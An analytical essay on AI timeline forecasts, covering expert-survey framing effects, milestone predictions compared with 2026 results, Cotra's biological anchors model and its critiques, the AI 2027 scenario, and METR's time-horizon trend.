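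(Grace and colleagues reported 2116, not 2110, for full automation.) Adamczewski's analysis of the same answers moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. Nearly all of that change comes from combining the two questions, since his method gives much the same 50% dates as the original when applied to each question separately. Because he used medians, the combined 80% date is earlier than the date for either question alone, which could not happen if he had averaged the curves.

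Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, along with the range of opinion, rather than a 50% date. Opinions varied widely when AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years: 15% of respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. Respondents don't seem to have known how far apart they were. On a separate question in the same survey, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

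### Asking for years or for probabilities

Part of the spread comes from how the questions are framed. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. It asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years in 2023. Both kinds of answer are points on the same probability curve, so a consistent person would give compatible answers to both versions.

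In 2023 the two groups gave different forecasts. People asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving typically chose one 20 years away. People asked for the chance within a set number of years typically said 30% for 20 years, and their median answer reached 50% only for 40 years. After curve fitting, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the second group's implied the same chance by 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate, which produced the published date of 2047.

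This 17-year framing effect is larger than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still real, because AI Impacts mixed the two versions in the same way both times, and even the later of the two 2023 dates is earlier than the combined 2022 date.

The question format matters more for comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities and asked for years, as did Walsh, and this format tends to produce earlier dates. Walsh's respondents might have put HLMI well after 2062 if he had asked them for the chance of it within 20 or 40 years, although he also gave them a list of years to choose from, which could have affected their answers too.

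### Asking about tasks or about jobs

The widest gap in the surveys is between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour. It was 69 years in 2023, although the two events should nearly coincide. That year, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation.

Grace and colleagues found similar gaps in 2016 and 2022, so this was not a fluke of one sample. They offer several possible reasons:

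- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so some of those asked about jobs may have allowed for a war or a collapse.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have given the date when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.
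- Before the question on full automation, respondents had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name one that they thought would be among the last to go.

The last of these seems too small to explain seven decades on its own, but thinking of a hard case could easily make the whole project look harder.

Respondents often named jobs close to their own as the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56.

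The 2016 answers about AI researchers have the same problem as those about full automation. Depending on where they had studied, respondents gave an even chance that AI research would be automated in 80 to 124 years, long after their date for machines that can do every task. Those from Asian universities expected all jobs to be automated (104 years) slightly before AI research (109 years), which is impossible, since AI research is a job. Curve fitting may have caused that five-year gap, but it can't explain the larger gap between the dates for AI research and for machines that can do every task.

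The two forecasts also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, with the 50% date for HLMI moving one year earlier and the date for full automation moving 26 years later. The full automation date then moved 48 years earlier in a single year. Answers that vary this much are poor evidence about the 22nd century, but they do suggest that the HLMI dates would be later if respondents first had to think about particular jobs.

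Readers seldom hear about the second question. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Who replied, and what they know about the future

About four in five of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2016 did not take part. People with strong views about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and the results would then exaggerate how common those views are. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept the survey to 12 minutes, promised confidentiality, offered payment and left the subject out of the invitation. They later compared public information on the respondents and on 399 people who had not replied, and found little difference in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin.

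This reply is reasonable, but it is weaker for dates than it seems, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person in the same data expected HLMI. Two groups could match on both and still disagree about the timing. The match on country of origin is better evidence, because region was strongly related to the dates. Grace and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out bias from something they did not measure.

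Even if everyone responded, a survey of AI conference authors would include only people who had chosen to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this among the limits of expert surveys because researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented. Such a bias would make the forecast dates too early.

Critics also doubt that AI researchers know much about the future of AI. Grace and colleagues raised this point in 2016, citing Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. They gave three reasons for hope. First, individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and experts could use similar regularities to forecast AI. Second, the average of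 many forecasts is usually more accurate than the forecast of a randomly chosen person. Third, many of the milestones were predicted to occur within ten years, so people could check the forecasts.

Averaging forecasts reduces only the errors that differ from person to person, so a wrong assumption shared by most researchers will still affect the average. By 2023, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues were more modest in their claims. They wrote that their respondents were experts in AI research but might lack skill at forecasting, and that the answers were one piece of evidence among several, not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

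Grace has a stronger defence of another survey result, the median 5% chance that respondents gave to human extinction or something similar. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that everyone who completed the survey answered about such outcomes in two different ways, with four wordings used across the sample. In 2023, three of the wordings produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%. The timing forecasts can't be defended in this way, because they shift by decades when the wording changes.

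### Milestones that have come due

Some milestone forecasts can now be checked against results, which was the third reason for hope given in 2016. The table compares some of the best-known forecasts with what machines could do in December 2026. The first seven dates come from the 2016 survey.

| Milestone | 50% date | December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Language models do this well for all the major languages | Settled, roughly on time |
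| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 | Settled, about three years early |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks have hauled freight on a few American highways | Open |
| Working in retail | 2031 | Machines do parts of the job | Open |
| Writing a bestseller | 2049 | An author can hide the use of AI, which makes this hard to check | Open |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | An AI model beat the top student's score in 2025 | Settled, about 25 years early |
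| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Surgeons still operate, with robots as tools | Open |
| Proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (2023 survey) | 2045 | AI has done this many times | Settled, about 19 years early |
| Solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank (2024 survey) | About 2054 | AI solved one in September 2026 | Settled, about 28 years early |

Some of these are easier to judge than others because of how they are worded. The standard for translation was a person fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator, and today's models easily exceed it. The Putnam is an annual exam for North American undergraduates, marked out of 120. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

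The open milestones are harder to judge because Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility. In 2023 they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, even if it chose not to. Human staff in shops therefore don't prove that the retail forecast is still unmet. For the four jobs, machines must also be cheaper than people, which a demonstration seldom shows.

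The table may overstate how cautious the researchers were, because a forecast for 2053 can already have proved too late but can't prove too early until 2053 has passed. Of the open milestones, truck driving has the earliest forecast date, 2027. If machines still can't do the whole job better and more cheaply than drivers by the end of that year, the typical researcher of 2016 was too optimistic about it.

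### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

This caution makes little difference to the mathematics forecasts, because they missed by so much. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2050. In December 2024 the median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The two figures may not be calculated in the same way, but there is no sign that the researchers thought the event was getting closer, although it happened 21 months after December 2024.

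In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

A 50% date of 2054 does not rule out a solution by 2026. If someone in December 2024 thought a solution equally likely in each coming year, as long as none had appeared yet, and reached 50% in 2054, they gave a solution by September 2026 a chance of about 4%. Anyone who expected progress to build up gradually would have given less. One event with a 4% chance would not be astonishing, but the Putnam and the journal theorems also came about two decades early. The three forecasts are closely related, so their errors amount to one large mistake about mathematics more than to three independent ones.

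Other forecasters did somewhat better, though few did well. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user called isinlor (2020) had asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and before the September proof 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered it, but their median was nearly twenty years closer than that of the conference authors, on a stricter question that also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

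In the 2025 survey, experts who gave an 81% chance of a solution by 2040 now have a very good Brier score, while those who gave 30% have a worse score than if they had answered 50%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes his error to a distinction that many people found natural, between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. He had expected AI to become good at the first kind, but thought the gap between the two might be larger than it was. In mathematics, at least, the gap was small. Armstrong and Sotala had relied on a similar distinction in 2012.

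The researchers also got the order of two milestones wrong. In 2023 they expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by 2040, five years before one could prove theorems worthy of the top journals. Machines proved such theorems first, and no robot is yet known to wire houses. One reason may be that a computer can check proofs, so a model can attempt millions of them in training and learn which ones work, whereas practising on house wiring is slower and more expensive.

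The early proofs are therefore weak evidence on whether 2047 is too late for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. That definition requires machines to do every task, so the date depends on the task that takes longest, which evidently was not mathematics. In 2023 the respondents had placed HLMI three years before the solution of a Millennium problem. The two dates can both make sense, since hardly any human worker can solve such a problem either, but few respondents seem to have worked out one answer from the other.

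## Forecasts based on computing power

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how fast the brain computes and worked out when computers would catch up. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more elaborate forecast of this kind, *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called the "biological anchors" report. She focused more on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, than on the speed of the finished machine. She estimated how much training compute a sufficiently powerful model would need and when somebody would be able to pay for it.

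She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. This is not quite the same as HLMI or AGI, because a machine that could do enough scientific research could have this effect without being able to nurse a patient.

### Six estimates of the training compute

Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train such a model, so Cotra used six guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures assume the training methods of 2020. For comparison, GPT-3, the largest language model of that year, took about 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train.

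| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | about 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | about 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | about 10^38 | 15% |
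| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first ones evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, multiplies the brain's roughly 10^15 operations a second by the 10^9 seconds that a person of about 32 has lived, which gives 10^24 operations. At 2020 prices, that much computing would have cost around $10 million. If transformative AI had cost so little, someone would probably have built it already, so the low weight makes sense. Several companies have since trained models with more than 10^24 operations without transforming the economy.

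For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the average number of animals alive at any one time (10^21, nearly all of them tiny worms) by the operations each performs per second (10^4) and the seconds since nervous systems appeared (10^16), for a total of 10^41 operations. The blogger Scott Alexander gives 10^45 in the later of his two articles on the report, but that seems to be a slip.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a model that performs 10^16 operations a second, ten times as many as a brain, on the assumption that engineers will be less efficient than evolution. A model of that size would need to learn from roughly 10^15 examples. What separates the three is the horizon, meaning how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well. If each example lasts half a minute, training takes about 10^15 × 30 × 10^16 operations, or a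 few times 10^32. Examples a thousand times as long, about eight hours each, raise the total to around 10^35, and examples of about a year raise it to 10^38. (These are round figures. Cotra spread each anchor over several powers of ten.)

Half of the total weight lies below the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, so 10^35, or a trillion times the training compute of GPT-3, is a fair summary of the table.

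### From operations to a year

Three trends would close this gap. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, depending on the anchor. She also assumed that some company would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the gross domestic product of the richest country.

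A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020. If the price halved twelve times by 2050, a dollar would then buy about 4 × 10^20. A training run costing one per cent of a $50 trillion economy, or $500 billion, could therefore use 2 × 10^32 operations. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed every three years, they would be about a thousand times as efficient by 2050. The run would then achieve as much as 2 × 10^35 operations would have in 2020, just above the 10^35 needed.

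Cotra did this calculation for every year and every anchor. Cotra then multiplied each anchor's weight by the chance that its training run would be affordable by a given year, and added the results to get the probability of transformative AI by that year. According to Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The probability could never rise above 90%, because Cotra had set aside 10% of the weight.

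The 50% date is close to 2060, the date conference authors gave for HLMI at about the same time. This closeness does not clearly confirm either forecast, because the events differ and Cotra chose the weights by judgement, presumably knowing roughly what her colleagues in the field expected.

### The revision of 2022

In 2020, Cotra's own estimate was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved that date to 2040. She now put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

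She gave three main reasons for the change:

- She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative.
- She had become more open to the idea that training on short tasks would be enough.
- AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

The first of these reasons is a change in the question, so part of the ten-year shift does not reflect a changed view of the world. The second could move the date considerably. If training takes 10^32 operations instead of 10^35, the calculation above gives a date of about 2038 instead of 2049. Cotra moved only part of her weight towards short horizons, so this reason alone would have moved her date by less than those 11 years. She also listed reasons for later dates, such as regulation and the enormous investment that the largest training runs would need.

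By 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the usual range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thinks the report got most of its premises right, including the boom in data-centre construction, but that its forecast was still about twenty years too late. Nobody can be sure of the size of that error until transformative AI exists, but he attributes it to a single number.

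### The speed of algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute later programs needed to match AlexNet, the best program for recognising photographs in 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

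She then slowed this down to two to three years, because researchers who work on photographs can aim directly at a well-defined test, whereas nobody could aim directly at transformative AI, which nobody had built. Progress might also have to come separately in vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust the number in the other direction.

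Those readers have been right so far. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so the compute needed for a given result halves roughly every four and a half months. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, stop being useful within a few years because models reach full marks. The researchers therefore used the tests that different models have in common to place all models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty. According to Epoch AI, which runs an index based on the same framework, the next step is to combine the rise in ability with data on how much compute went into each model, and estimate how much of the rise came from extra compute and how much from better software.

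The table shows how the forecast changes when only the speed of algorithmic progress varies. The calculations start from the trillionfold gap between the computation used to train GPT-3 and 10^35 operations, and they keep Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending.

| Source of the rate | Compute needed halves every | Year in which a company can afford the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slow end of her range | 3 years | 2049 |
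| Cotra, fast end of her range | 2 years | 2044 |
| Hernandez and Brown, without Cotra's adjustment | 16 months | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's threefold a year, as Alexander reports it | 7.6 months | 2033 |
| Ho and colleagues, sixfold a year | 4.6 months | 2029 |

Replacing Cotra's rate with the sixfold one removes 15 to 20 years from the forecast. Her downward adjustment accounts for four to nine of those years, and the rest comes from her reliance on a study of photographs. No other input affects the forecast as much. Alexander points out that the strange-looking anchors, which attracted most of the ridicule, hardly matter. The model gives almost the same dates with only the medium-horizon anchor, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

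Others have redone the full model with similar results. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the 50% date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's assumptions with measurements from Epoch AI. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with algorithmic efficiency, had been growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. With the measured figures, Davidson's model gave 2030.

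The study of photographs was a poor guide, according to Alexander, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds a more specific reason. The largest single improvement in language models was the Transformer, a network design that replaced an older one in 2017 and 2018. Its advantage grows with the size of the model, so a comparison between small programs would miss most of it. Another large gain came in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistaken rule about how to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. That correction can happen only once, which is a reason to be cautious about extending any of these rates.

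The sixfold estimate is itself very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model's results falls. Despite its title, the paper's overall estimate is about twentyfold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold. At a twentyfold rate, the calculation above makes the training run affordable early in 2026. Since the economy is not growing ten times as fast, the rate and the rest of the calculation cannot both be right. The rate is the most likely error, because matching a result is easier than achieving it first. A company trying to match last year's best model can train on that model's answers, which the company that built it could not do.

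Cotra might have caught the problem by treating the rate as uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her for using fixed values for the price trend and the algorithmic trend instead of ranges. Ranges would have produced a wider forecast, with more probability on early dates. With fixed values, the model gave a less than 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2030.

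### Training compute in 2026

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed a figure that allows an unusually direct test of the method. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that this figure includes the later stages of training, and quotes the remark that "in many cases they used considerably less".

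Cotra's assumptions implied that the largest training run of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion and use about 7 × 10^26 operations. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a seventh as many operations. If training compute were the main limit on AI, those models should have been weaker than her forecast implied. Instead, AI was so far ahead of her forecast that people were moving their predicted dates a decade or two earlier.

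The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same page, thinks the largest models of the year, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for one of them. That would still be below Cotra's projection, though not by much. Anthropic is also only one company. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier, so they were not just the small, cheap ones.

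Kaplan's explanation is that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one training run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its research. If nobody exceeded that figure, the forecast would depend only on algorithms, the input to which Cotra had given the least attention. Better algorithms would have to supply the whole remaining factor of a billion between 10^26 and 10^35. At Cotra's slower rate this would take 90 years from 2020, until about 2110. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, it would take less than 12 years, until 2031.

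Computing power still matters, but much of it goes to uses that Cotra's model did not count. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the price Cotra projected, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, generating training data and running the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Cotra's model treated compute and algorithms as separate trends. If Kaplan is right on both points, progress in algorithms depends on compute, so a shortage of chips would slow both.

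Kaplan's figures also raise doubts about whether a single quantity of compute can represent ability. Companies train a language model in two stages. It first learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems. 机器之心 lists three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which were almost equally good at predicting text. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them and scored 137. Cotra's anchors concern total training compute, so in principle they cover both stages, but the same number of computing operations evidently does not add the same amount of ability in each.

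A more awkward problem with using algorithmic progress to rescue the method is that nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement that compute doesn't explain. If AI models turn out better than their compute would suggest, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress goes up, and the forecasting model fits again. Crox had five years of results that Cotra lacked, so his date of 2030 shows that her framework can accommodate what happened, not that it predicted it. That is less impressive when one input can be adjusted to cover whatever the others fail to explain.

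### Does the brain constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "the trick that never works", opens with an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988, in which Moravec predicts strong AI by about 2010.

Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs barely helps in estimating how much the other needs. He compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use power differently. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computing operations. The number needed depends on the algorithm, which nobody knew in 2021.

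He also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make Cotra's figures irrelevant. If the existing approach would take until the 2050s, he argued, many clever people would spend the decades before then looking for a better one, and they would probably succeed. His opinion that the dates were too late came from his own view of AI and did not follow from his opinion that the method carried very little information.

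Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had called the report the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of, "with some caveats", in Karnofsky (2021), *Forecasting transformative AI*. He replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report as an attempt to pinpoint a date, while he himself used it to set bounds. He also denied that it assumed transformative AI would come from the machine learning of the day. He argued that if a wasteful method, one that trains an enormous model by trial and error, would work with 10^35 operations, then transformative AI should arrive at the latest when somebody can afford that many, barring a catastrophe or a decision to stop. A cleverer method would only bring it sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's new approaches are a reason to expect an earlier date, and the report remains useful against people who think that AI is centuries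 away.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer. In his essay, an imaginary speaker for Open Philanthropy suggests that the estimate might serve as a "soft upper bound". However, engineers who do not understand intelligence might need more computation than any of the anchors allow. Evolution produced brains, but that does not prove that these engineers can produce intelligence with the same number of operations. They might train the enormous model and find that it does not work. The two men disagreed about whether computing power would be enough without an understanding of intelligence, and a comparison with the brain cannot settle that.

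Developments since 2021 have supported Karnofsky more on this point. Larger models trained in much the same way kept improving, and Alexander sees no change since then big enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. The closest candidate is letting models reason at length before they answer, a practice that spread from 2024. Yudkowsky was still closer on the date, because he had said that either the existing approach would succeed early or a new one would replace it, and the first seems to be happening.

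An upper bound in the 2050s is compatible with transformative AI in 2028, 2035 or 2050, so early arrival would not count against Karnofsky. But such a bound would give little help to anyone using the report to decide how soon to prepare. Early arrival would also not settle the argument about the brain, because the training records would fit both sides' explanations. If a model trained with 10^26 operations proved transformative in 2031, Cotra's defenders could say that the task needed 10^35 operations in 2020 and that algorithms had since become a billion times as efficient, while Yudkowsky could say that the 10^35 figure had never been relevant.

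## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027*, the most widely discussed forecast of 2025, depended on how quickly AI models were learning to do longer pieces of work, whereas Cotra's forecast depended on how much computing power a company could buy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published it in April 2025. It tells the story of an American AI company whose systems take over its research in 2027 and become superintelligent around the end of that year.

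The authors worked with the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in Berkeley. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written an earlier scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which he predicted models that reason step by step and American limits on chip exports. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later reassessed Cotra's report, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

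The story has two alternative endings, and its appendices contain numerical forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland guesses that the authors saw only a 10% or 20% chance that the goal they gave their fictional AI would prove correct. A story has to choose one possibility at each step, so events could differ from it in most details without refuting the forecasts.

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column, describes Kokotajlo writing the main steps on a whiteboard:

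- **Superhuman coder, early 2027.** AI does the work of the best software engineers, faster and more cheaply.
- **Superhuman AI researcher, mid-2027.** AI also takes over the rest of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher, late 2027 or early 2028.** AI becomes far better at AI research than any person.
- **Artificial superintelligence, soon afterwards.** AI is far better than people at almost all intellectual work.

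Each step is supposed to speed up research and so bring the next one closer. The date of superintelligence therefore depends heavily on when the first step happens and how much research speeds up once AI can write all the code.

### Why the title says 2027

The year in the title was the authors' most likely single year, or mode, which can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 47% later or never. The mode is 2027 because no other single year is more likely, but the median is 2028 because the total probability is only 35% by the end of 2027 and passes 50% during 2028.

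The AI 2027 scenario roughly matched Kokotajlo's position in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving that fast. The title did not convey this, and many readers took 2027 for a firm prediction.

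### How METR measures a time horizon

The main evidence for the date of the first step came from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the system works for two hours, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

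To time most of the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. It uses the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve can be written as

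p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives 80%.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Those two figures make b about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These chances are averages over different tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

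METR's first study found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of this acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower and GPT-5's was 55% higher, so the measured growth between them was faster.

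### From a time horizon to a date

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster must decide how long the horizon has to be. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo guessed that this would require an 80% horizon of one year, down from his earlier guess of three years, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

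The starting point is also uncertain. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, presumably because the model was near that limit. Suppose that its 50% horizon was 16 hours and that its 80% horizon was about five and a half times shorter, as GPT-5's was. The 80% horizon in May would then have been about three hours. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings still needed was

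log₂(2000 / 3) ≈ 9.4

and the time needed is 9.4 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Basis | 80% horizon reaches one year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | May 2031 |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | September 2029 |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | August 2028 |
| 131 days at first, then 10% shorter each time | Assumption of accelerating growth | August 2028 |

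The date depends more on the doubling time than on the target. If Kokotajlo had kept his requirement of three years, the date in the second row would be only seven months later, whereas the choice among METR's three measured rates moves it by almost three years.

The forecast has also changed quickly as new models have come out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in August 2025 that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by August 2029, assuming that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 170 days. The same calculation gives June 2028 with a starting point of May 2026 and a doubling time of 131 days.

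Such calculations treat every doubling as an equal step, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the steps are unequal. Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

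This could mean that the trend since 2023 exaggerates progress, because the best models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025. But the horizon kept growing above that range. On METR's newer task set, it rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling about every 113 days. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is imprecise, with a confidence interval from under three hours to just over twelve.

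### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's own warnings about its task set limit what anyone can conclude from these dates. The tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs, by contrast, involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

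The human times are also for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An engineer who has worked on the same program for years might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The forecast depends most on measurements of the longest tasks, which are the least reliable. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks that it thought would take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By June, METR (2026) had given Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do, because the tasks were too easy. METR thought the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

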